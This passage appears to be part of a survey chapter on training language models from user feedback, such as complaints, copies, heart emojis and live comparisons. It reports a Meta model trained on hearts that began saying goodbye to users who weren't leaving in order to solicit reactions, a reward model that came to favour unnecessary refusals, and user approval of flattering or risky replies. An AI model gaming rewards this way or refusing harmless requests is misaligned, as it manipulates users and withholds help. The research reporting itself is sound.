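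**WildFeedback** (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) follows the steps in the student's example. It used GPT-4o to check 148,715 conversations for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. GPT-4o found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. Its agreement with human experts, corrected for chance, was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, about as high as the experts' agreement with each other.

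In one version of the dataset, GPT-4o wrote the chosen response, and ChatGPT's original response was the rejected one. In the on-policy version, the model being trained wrote both responses, but it was given a summary of the user's preferences only when writing the chosen one. Smaller models followed these preferences only about half the time, so the researchers discarded the pairs in which the model had not followed them.

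Training on the GPT-4o version raised the small model Phi 3's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended requests, from 24.3% to 34.9%. But training on GPT-4o's responses to UltraFeedback prompts, with no user reactions, raised it to 32.5%, so most of the improvement may have come from imitating a stronger model. Another model, Qwen 2, did slightly better when trained on the UltraFeedback version.

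A GPT-4 model compared Llama 3 trained on WildFeedback with the same model trained on UltraFeedback, using requests where real users had expressed dissatisfaction. The WildFeedback version won 45.5% of the time and lost 38.8%. Its win rate rose to 50.8% when the judge also saw a summary of what the user had wanted. GPT-4o had found the complaints, summarized the preferences and written the chosen responses. In a check of judgments made with these summaries, the GPT-4 judge agreed with people 57% of the time, while people agreed with each other 63% of the time.

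**Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction** (RLHI) adds a description of each user, drawn from their past conversations. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta and Johns Hopkins University tested two versions. One rewrites responses that users had complained about. The other doesn't require complaints. The model generates 64 responses to a request, and a reward model given the user's description picks the best and worst as a pair.

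To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers kept the users' messages and had Llama 3.1 8B generate new assistant responses. As in HelpSteer3-Preference, the users' later messages were reactions to responses that were no longer in the conversations. The researchers removed rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality pairs. Without this filtering, training on rewrites raised the win rate by 2.5 percentage points instead of about 23.

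OpenAI's o3 compared each trained model's responses with ChatGPT's originals, in conversations from 100 users whose earlier chats showed what they liked:

| Llama 3.1 8B, by training method | Win rate against ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| No further training | 32.5% |
| Responses written again without the complaint | 46.3% |
| Responses rewritten using the complaint | 52.0% |
| Pairs chosen using the user's description | 51.3% |

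Rewriting the responses without the complaint therefore produced about 14 of the 19.5 points gained by rewriting. Ten people, who each judged 50 responses, also preferred the models trained with RLHI to the original Llama 72.6% or 74.0% of the time, depending on the version. This is good evidence that the training helped, but it doesn't show how much the complaints added, because the original Llama had no RLHI training at all. The ten people also had to judge what somebody else would want.

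Jin and colleagues found no public record of real users correcting a model's reasoning on difficult problems, so they simulated these corrections. The simulated users pointed out which step of a mathematical solution was wrong, without giving the right answer. Training on the corrected solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, scored against known answers rather than by a model's judgement.

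**WildReward** is a reward model, and it needs no pairs. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, used the open model gpt-oss-120b to sort users' follow-up messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. In a first sample, about 82% of messages expressed no clear opinion, 17% were negative and 1% positive. The researchers dropped the neutral level from the final data and numbered the remaining four from 1 to 4. The reward model estimates the probability that a response belongs above each of the lower three levels, and adds these up:

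score = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the score is 2.5.

To find more positive examples, Peng and colleagues counted a relevant follow-up question as a sign of engagement. But Liu and colleagues used categories that count a request for missing information as negative, so the two schemes could give the same message opposite labels. If the student asks "how heavy is it?" after a laptop recommendation, she may be interested in the laptop or annoyed that the assistant left out its weight.

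A small number of misleading complaints can have a large effect. Users sometimes complained when ChatGPT had rightly refused a request, and the researchers corrected 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the data. With these corrections, a small version of WildReward preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer 90.4% of the time, up from 28.5%. But the corrections apparently also taught it to favor some unnecessary refusals, as its accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer was correct, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

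The larger version, with eight billion parameters, scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore style and length. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, another standard test, the eight-billion-parameter model scored 86.0%, which was worse than most of the conventional models. The best score was 95.1%.

Peng and colleagues then used WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B with DPO. Llama's average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6 when it wrote new responses throughout training, but to only 58.6 when the responses were collected in advance. The user reactions came from old conversations with ChatGPT, but a reward model trained on them could still give on-policy labels to Llama's new responses.

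### How much the complaint adds

To test whether knowing the complaint helps, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini replace responses that users had disliked. They trained the small model Vicuna-7B on the replacements, then had GPT-4 score its answers on MT-Bench, which has short, handwritten questions, and WildBench, which has longer requests from real users.

| Training data from WildChat | MT-Bench | WildBench |
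|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New responses written without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New responses written with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaint helped on MT-Bench but made the model worse on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already explain what the user wants. A model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow such detailed instructions less closely.

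Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that complaints are more useful than such results suggest, and that AI judges fail to notice the improvement. To test this, they took good responses to difficult requests and inserted 2,000 errors. One example of such an error changes a database command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes every account. They then asked models to improve the responses, with or without simulated feedback explaining the problem. They repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints, where a model decided whether the revision had dealt with the complaint:

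| Model revising the response | Type of problem | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Inserted error | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Inserted error | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Real complaint | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | Real complaint | 26% | 53% |

The researchers looked only at cases where the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and the revision made without it had not. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two without seeing the feedback. For real complaints, it preferred the fixed response only 34% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written both, and 54% when Qwen3-8B had. Revisions made without feedback changed style more often, and the judge seems to have preferred those changes.

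The figures for real complaints are weak evidence, because the model that decided which problems were fixed agreed poorly with human annotators (0.24, corrected for chance). For inserted errors the agreement was 0.81, but the judge still preferred Gemini 3 Flash's fixed response only 54.6% of the time. This supports the researchers' main point that a judge that can't find an error itself will often miss the benefit of having a user point it out. Tests with AI judges may therefore underestimate what complaints add. Asking the users who complained to compare the two revisions would be a better test.

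Developers can also learn from a complaint without building a preference pair. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that compares the model's original behavior with what it would have done had it known the user's next message, then trains it toward the latter. On WildChat, this made models better at following instructions without reducing their other abilities.

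### Silence and unequal reactions

Users can also react without writing anything, for example by copying or sharing a response. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers as they read responses. Adding these data raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. But most developers can't track their users' gaze through a webcam, and have to work out what it means when a user doesn't react.

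*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with these labels. People often like a response without reacting to it, so silence doesn't mean dislike. They also react to some kinds of response more than others. For example, people copy facts into their notes but seldom copy a friendly chat, even if they enjoyed it.

The paper assumes that a user copies a response only if they like it and are also in a situation where they would act on that. Let p be the probability that the user likes the response and t the probability that they would act. The chance of a copy is then p × t, and the chance that the user liked a response they didn't copy is

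P(liked, given no copy) = p × (1 − t) / (1 − p × t)

Suppose users like 60% of responses of both kinds:

| Response | Probability of acting (t) | Copied | Liked, among those not copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factual answer | 80% | 48% | 23% |
| A reply in a friendly chat | 10% | 6% | 57% |

A reward model trained with missing reactions counted as dislikes would rate the factual answers as eight times as likely to please users as the other answers, although users like both kinds equally often.

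The correction, called ImplicitRM, trains one predictor for p and another for t. It uses the formula to divide each silent case between "liked" and "disliked", so an uncopied chat reply in this example would count as 57% liked. It then updates both predictors and repeats.

To measure the gain, Wang and colleagues took three datasets with explicit ratings and hid most of the positive ones, as if users had stayed silent. The table shows how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model explained, where 1 would be perfect:

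| Dataset | Silence treated as dislike | Best earlier correction | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Treating users' silence as dislike is a mistake, though earlier methods recovered most of the resulting loss. An assistant trained with ImplicitRM also scored higher on a safety test than one trained with the uncorrected reward model (0.93 against 0.84), as judged by the AI model DeepSeek-V3.2.

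These silences were simulated, and real ones may be harder to correct. If people copy 6% of one kind of response, they may like 60% of those responses and copy a tenth of the ones they like, or like only 10% and copy 60% of those. The number of copies is the same in both cases. The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that the method has correctly estimated both how likely people are to like a response and how likely they are to copy one they like. The method also treats every copy as a sign of approval, so it would mislabel a terrible answer that someone copied to show a friend.

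Developers can reduce the uncertainty by combining several kinds of evidence. For example, *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) trains shopping assistants on both what customers do and the corrections they write during the conversation.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Some products let users react with one tap. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained models on the heart emojis that users of its Meta AI chatbot could add to a response. Only about 0.1% of responses received one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, oversampling responses with hearts so that they made up 10% of the data, and counted every response without a heart as a negative example. Wang and colleagues warn against treating a lack of feedback as negative.

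Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. When the share of responses with hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds of returning were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. People who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and be more likely to return, so this doesn't show that getting more hearts would make people return.

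The reward model was very good at predicting hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users gave them. Meta then trained three versions of a new model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts, and assigned users to them at random:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
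|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts were so rare that a 28% increase meant about 128 per 100,000 responses instead of 100. The increase in users' hearts shows that the training worked as intended, while the fall in helpfulness was measured by a reward model trained on annotators' preferences.

People often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, and responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts began saying goodbye when the user wasn't leaving, sometimes in several replies in a row, which is direct evidence of a model learning to solicit reactions. Both versions trained on hearts also became more cheerful and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

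Meta's test, like the GPT-4o update and the high ratings for risky conversations with Claude, shows that users can approve of responses for reasons other than how well they help. The heart reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes gave proper refusals low scores. Removing unsafe examples from its training data barely helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to limit the damage.

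A correction for unequal reactions might reduce the false goodbyes if it could account for people giving hearts at the end of a chat whether or not the last message was especially good. But it's impossible to tell from hearts alone whether people like warm farewells more or are just readier to react when a chat ends. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the response also scores well for helpfulness. This should still allow a goodbye when the user is leaving, but they had not yet tried it.

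## What data each design leaves for training

A heart or a complaint applies to the one response the user saw. Live comparisons cover two or more responses, but the conversation continues from only one of them, so the developer never sees what the user would have written after the others.

### One conversation out of 64

Suppose the nursing student's conversation lasts six turns and she chooses between two responses at each. Even if she would write only one possible message after each response, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible conversations, and she has one of them. The full tree contains 126 responses (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64). She sees 12 of these, and her choices produce six labels.

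Her later labels depend on her earlier choices. She picked the single recommendation at the first turn, so the developer learns nothing about how the assistant should continue after asking about her bag. If most people pick quick recommendations, the dataset will contain few examples of what the assistant should do after asking a question.

Later responses also tend to copy the style of earlier ones. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a Meta chatbot that plays characters created by users. In one experiment, they removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so adding emojis couldn't raise the score. The chatbot's average emoji use still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per response during training, apparently because it was copying earlier messages. Similarly, if the student picks a cheerful first response, both of the next ones may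 be cheerful too, and her choice between them can't show that she is tired of the cheerful tone.

When Nie and colleagues compare two versions of the chatbot before release, the software continues from a randomly chosen response, regardless of which one the annotator preferred. A developer could also collect training labels this way, and the data would include what happens after rejected responses. But people would have to continue from the response they liked less about half the time, which is reasonable to ask of a paid annotator but not of someone who needs help.

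With a log, a developer can generate any number of alternative responses for any turn. This works well for that turn, but the user's next message was a reply to the original response and may not fit the new one. The developer can drop the rest of the conversation, have a person or a model write new messages, or keep the old ones despite the mismatch, as HelpSteer3-Preference did.

Liu and colleagues point out that many training methods treat prompts as independent, so a six-turn conversation becomes six separate prompts, each with its history attached. Nie and colleagues likewise keep the recorded history fixed and train the model only on the last response. This makes every turn usable, but the training ignores how a response affects what the user writes next.

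### Most PRISM pairs come from the opening turn

With up to four responses to each opening message in PRISM and two to each later one, the totals that Kirk and colleagues published allow at most this many pairs:

| Part of the conversation | Turns | Pairs per turn | Possible pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening turn | 8,011 | 6 | 48,066 | 71% |
| Later turns | 19,161 | 1 | 19,161 | 29% |

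The true number is lower because some models failed to respond. If every missing response came from a different opening turn, about 42,000 opening pairs would remain, or 69% of the total.

Ties probably remove more of the later pairs, since their scores were closer, and close pairs are also harder to learn from. In *Llama 2* (2023), which describes an early family of Meta's chat models, a reward model correctly predicted which response annotators found more helpful 80.7% of the time when they called it "significantly better", but only 54.7% of the time when they called it "negligibly better" or were unsure.

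A developer who trains on every PRISM pair therefore mostly teaches a model how to answer an opening message. Giving each turn the same total weight would reverse the proportions, with 29% of the weight on opening turns and 71% on later ones. It would also stop a misplaced slider in an opening turn, which affects three pairs, from counting three times as much as a mistake in a later turn. But it would put most of the weight on the pairs whose responses are hardest to tell apart.

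### How a dataset ages

A reward model learns from the responses people labeled, but the assistant keeps changing as it trains and may eventually write responses that the reward model can't score accurately. This apparently happened with the twelfth version of Meta's character chatbot. The reward model scored the new version above the old one 70.7% of the time on conversations from users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. In a test with real users, engagement depth, a measure of how much active users use the chatbot, was 2.9% lower than with the previous version. Nie and colleagues have since tried to keep reward-model win rates below 65%.

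Developers can also collect new labels as the model changes. For *Llama 2*, annotators wrote a message, chose between responses from two variants of the model, and delivered their labels in weekly batches. Meta trained five successive versions with RLHF. Before each new round, it gathered labels on the latest models because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on unfamiliar responses. The collection had 14 stages by Lambert's count and grew to 1,418,091 comparisons.

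Live collection suits this approach because anyone who chats with the latest model is labeling its current responses. The annotators don't have to be employees. Cai and Li note that the two responses shown to an ordinary user can come from two versions of one model or from two *checkpoints* (copies saved at different stages of training).

Nie and colleagues measured how well an old reward model handles new labels. Some of their annotators read recorded conversations and judged the last response, while others chatted with a character and judged its responses at each turn. The table shows how often a reward model trained on data up to September 23, 2024 predicted the choices in four batches:

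| Batch | Recorded conversations | Live conversations |
|---|---|---|
| September 23 (the latest in its training data) | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| October 18 | 57.2% | 50.3% |
| November 18 | 55.8% | 50.0% |
| December 29 | 57.5% | 51.3% |

Within a month, the reward model did no better than chance on live conversations. Its accuracy didn't fall any further between October and December, although we would expect it to if the age of the data were the only cause. The batches may also have differed in their topics or in the models that wrote the responses.

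Old labels were still worth keeping, since a reward model trained on all the batches predicted 74.2% of the September choices from recorded conversations, slightly more than the older one had. Meta later took a similar approach with Llama 3, training reward models on all its preference data but using only the latest batches for DPO (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Recent batches make sense for DPO because it directly changes how likely the assistant is to write the stored responses, and there may be little to gain from discouraging a response it would no longer write.

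### Fresh and stored responses compared

Lambert says that the need for on-policy data is "not well documented". Recent experiments suggest that this need depends on how good the model already is.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO on pairs from UltraFeedback. They used either the stored responses or new ones from the model in training. A separate preference model, PairRM, labeled all the pairs, so the judge was always the same. The table shows each model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length:

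| Training data | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Stored responses | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| The model's own responses | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Stored responses in two rounds | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Stored responses, then its own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Llama-3 was already a capable assistant and gained about three times as much from its own responses as from stored ones. Zephyr, which started out much weaker, gained more from stored responses at first but more from its own in the second round. Sun and colleagues suggest that models need varied examples first and high-quality ones later, and a weak model's own responses may be neither varied nor high-quality.

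*InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a similar pattern. A Mistral model with little previous training learned more from pairs written by the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B than from its own, while models already trained as assistants did better with their own. *CroCo* (2026) instead took responses from a smaller model, aya-3B, to train the nine-billion-parameter EuroLLM. EuroLLM's scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often not at all, far less than when it trained on its own responses.

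The benefit of on-policy data also depends on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that such data helps mainly where answers are right or wrong, as in mathematics, and makes little difference in open-ended tasks such as creative writing. Old labels may therefore stay useful for longer in tasks that depend on taste, where developers also most need human judgment.

Sometimes the only labels available are for an older system's outputs. Amazon wanted to improve a newer model, GPT-OSS 120B, but had only human corrections of an older system's translations. Each pair consisted of a corrected translation, marked as preferred, and the original. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) found that the corrections stayed close to the old system's wording and were often worse overall than the new model's own translations, though better in style and fluency.

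DPO's formula depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can widen the gap by making a correction more likely even when the model's current translation is better. On English-to-Hindi translation, DPO lowered the share of passages that passed all seven quality checks by 0.4 percentage points, which is no real change.

Dhaipule and colleagues designed a method that learns from the corrections without copying them. It tends to make both the stored correction and the old system's original translation less likely, but it reduces the original's probability more. It also adds a penalty if the model becomes less likely to write its own earlier translation, and limits how far each word's probabilities can shift. The pass rate rose by 14.9 points with all three parts, or 13.8 when professional translators did the checking, but by no more than 0.6 with any one part alone. The method also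 lowered the pass rate for accuracy by 5.4 points, partly because the model simplified too much. Amazon had no fresh corrections to compare, so we don't know how much better they would have been.

Another approach, described in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is to retrain the reward model periodically, giving more weight to old comparisons whose responses the current assistant would still be likely to write. This improved both summaries and chat. But the developer must record which model wrote each response and keep a copy of that model to calculate how likely it was to write that response.

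### New responses to old prompts

A developer can keep the old prompts and replace the responses and labels. In some of the experiments in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), for example, the model to be trained wrote six new responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. The researchers then paired the best response with the worst, or paired two at random. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) explains that a developer can generate such a batch in advance and mix it with older data, which avoids needing a judge throughout training.

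If a reward model scores the new responses, no person has judged them, and any mistakes it learned from the old labels carry over to the new ones. Human annotators can judge the responses instead, but the people who wrote the prompts are usually no longer available.

Prompts also become outdated, because a user's fourth message, for example, replies to what the assistant at the time had just written. Nie and colleagues trained one version of a model on conversations with their latest chatbot and another on conversations with earlier ones. Both versions wrote new responses during training, so only the prompts and their histories differed. In a test with real users, engagement depth was 10.6% higher for the version trained on the latest conversations. This difference is large, although the older conversations may also have covered different topics, and more engagement doesn't mean that the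 responses were more helpful.

Prompts can also become too easy as the model improves, so Meta gave Llama 3 more complex prompts after each round. Nie and colleagues find prompts that are still useful by generating several responses to each and selecting the prompts whose reward model scores vary most. They first tried selecting the prompts with the lowest average scores, but the reward model gave longer conversations lower scores, so this produced four times too many role-play and romance prompts.

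### Cost, consent and public release

The designs also differ in how many labels a developer can afford and what it may do with them:

| Design | Example of scale | Main cost | Who determines the topics | Whose consent matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid live conversations | 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 | Wages for writing and judging | The annotators, within their instructions | The annotators' |
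| Paid annotation of old prompts | 40,476 items in HelpSteer3-Preference | Wages for reading and judging | The developer | The prompt authors' and the annotators' |
| Comparisons by ordinary users | 82 million votes on Arena | Generating a second response | The users | The users' |
| Users' reactions | 186,000 responses in WildReward | Running a model that reads the logs | The users | The users' |

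PRISM's labels were cheap, at about 23p per scored response. Its 1,500 participants earned £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes, or roughly £15,750 in total. These figures exclude Prolific's fees, the models and the researchers' time. If a $500,000 commercial contract delivered 25,000 usable comparisons, each would cost $20. The real cost may be higher, because labels can become outdated before the developer is ready to train on them. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that never contributed to a final model.

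Developers can save money by paying for only one label per item of training data. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair, then trained one reward model on a random label for each pair and another only on pairs where all three had agreed. On a test set of unanimous pairs, the two models were about equally accurate (71.0% and 70.9%). On a test set with one random label per pair, training barely improved accuracy. Extra labels are therefore more useful for testing a reward model than for training it, at least for conversational preferences, though factual questions may need more agreement.

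A developer can influence the topics of live conversations only in advance. Kirk and colleagues grouped 70% of PRISM's opening messages into 22 topics. People with no set subject tended to ask about recipes, travel or popular culture, while those told to choose something controversial often asked about abortion or the Israel–Palestine conflict. If the conversations are already stored, the developer can choose which ones to include. For example, Nie and colleagues limit each character to 3% of the sample and take at least 10% of it from opening turns.

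Privacy is easier to handle when people know from the start that they are contributing to a dataset. PRISM's participants gave informed consent. The researchers replaced their identities with codes, checked the text for personal details and prohibited anyone who uses the data from identifying them. The researchers warn that risks remain because participants talked about sensitive subjects.

Someone using a chatbot for their own purposes may not expect a stranger to read the conversation months later. Meta's pipeline for the character chatbot filters out identifying information before annotators see the conversations. This protects users but can remove context that annotators need. If someone asks for help replying to their manager's email, an annotator may need the names and job titles to judge whether a reply is suitable or rude.

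Few of these data become public. Lambert reports that as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them. Contracts with data companies often prohibit publication by default, sometimes in the fine print. PRISM's data and code are public, but they come from a research project, not from the training of a particular model. Many new teams use AI feedback or existing reward models instead of collecting human labels.

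### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have trained models on live and retrospective labels for the same prompts. The closest comparisons each also change something else. In the Polish project, live dialogues and later rankings produced equally good models, but the prompts were different. WildReward had mixed results against conventional reward models, but it was trained on users' reactions instead of their choices. Sun and colleagues kept the prompts and the judge the same, but they were testing the effect of the responses' age, and the judge was a model.

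Nie and colleagues came closest to comparing the two kinds of label within one company. Their latest reward model predicted 74.6% of the choices from recorded conversations but only 65.0% of those from live ones. However, the prompts differed, and labels that are easier to predict aren't necessarily better. Hidden context may make live choices harder to predict, and people who write messages as well as judge responses may be more careless. In the test with three annotators, the same reward model scored 71.0% on unanimous labels and 60.2% on single ones, so noise alone can make a larger difference than the one between recorded and live conversations.

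A direct test would save both responses from each turn of a live conversation, along with the user's choice. The user would judge the same pairs again after the conversation, and outside annotators would judge them from the log. Researchers could then train three otherwise identical models, one on each set of labels. They would need to compare the models on a separate measure, such as whether later users solved their problems, because a model trained on live choices would have an advantage at predicting live choices.
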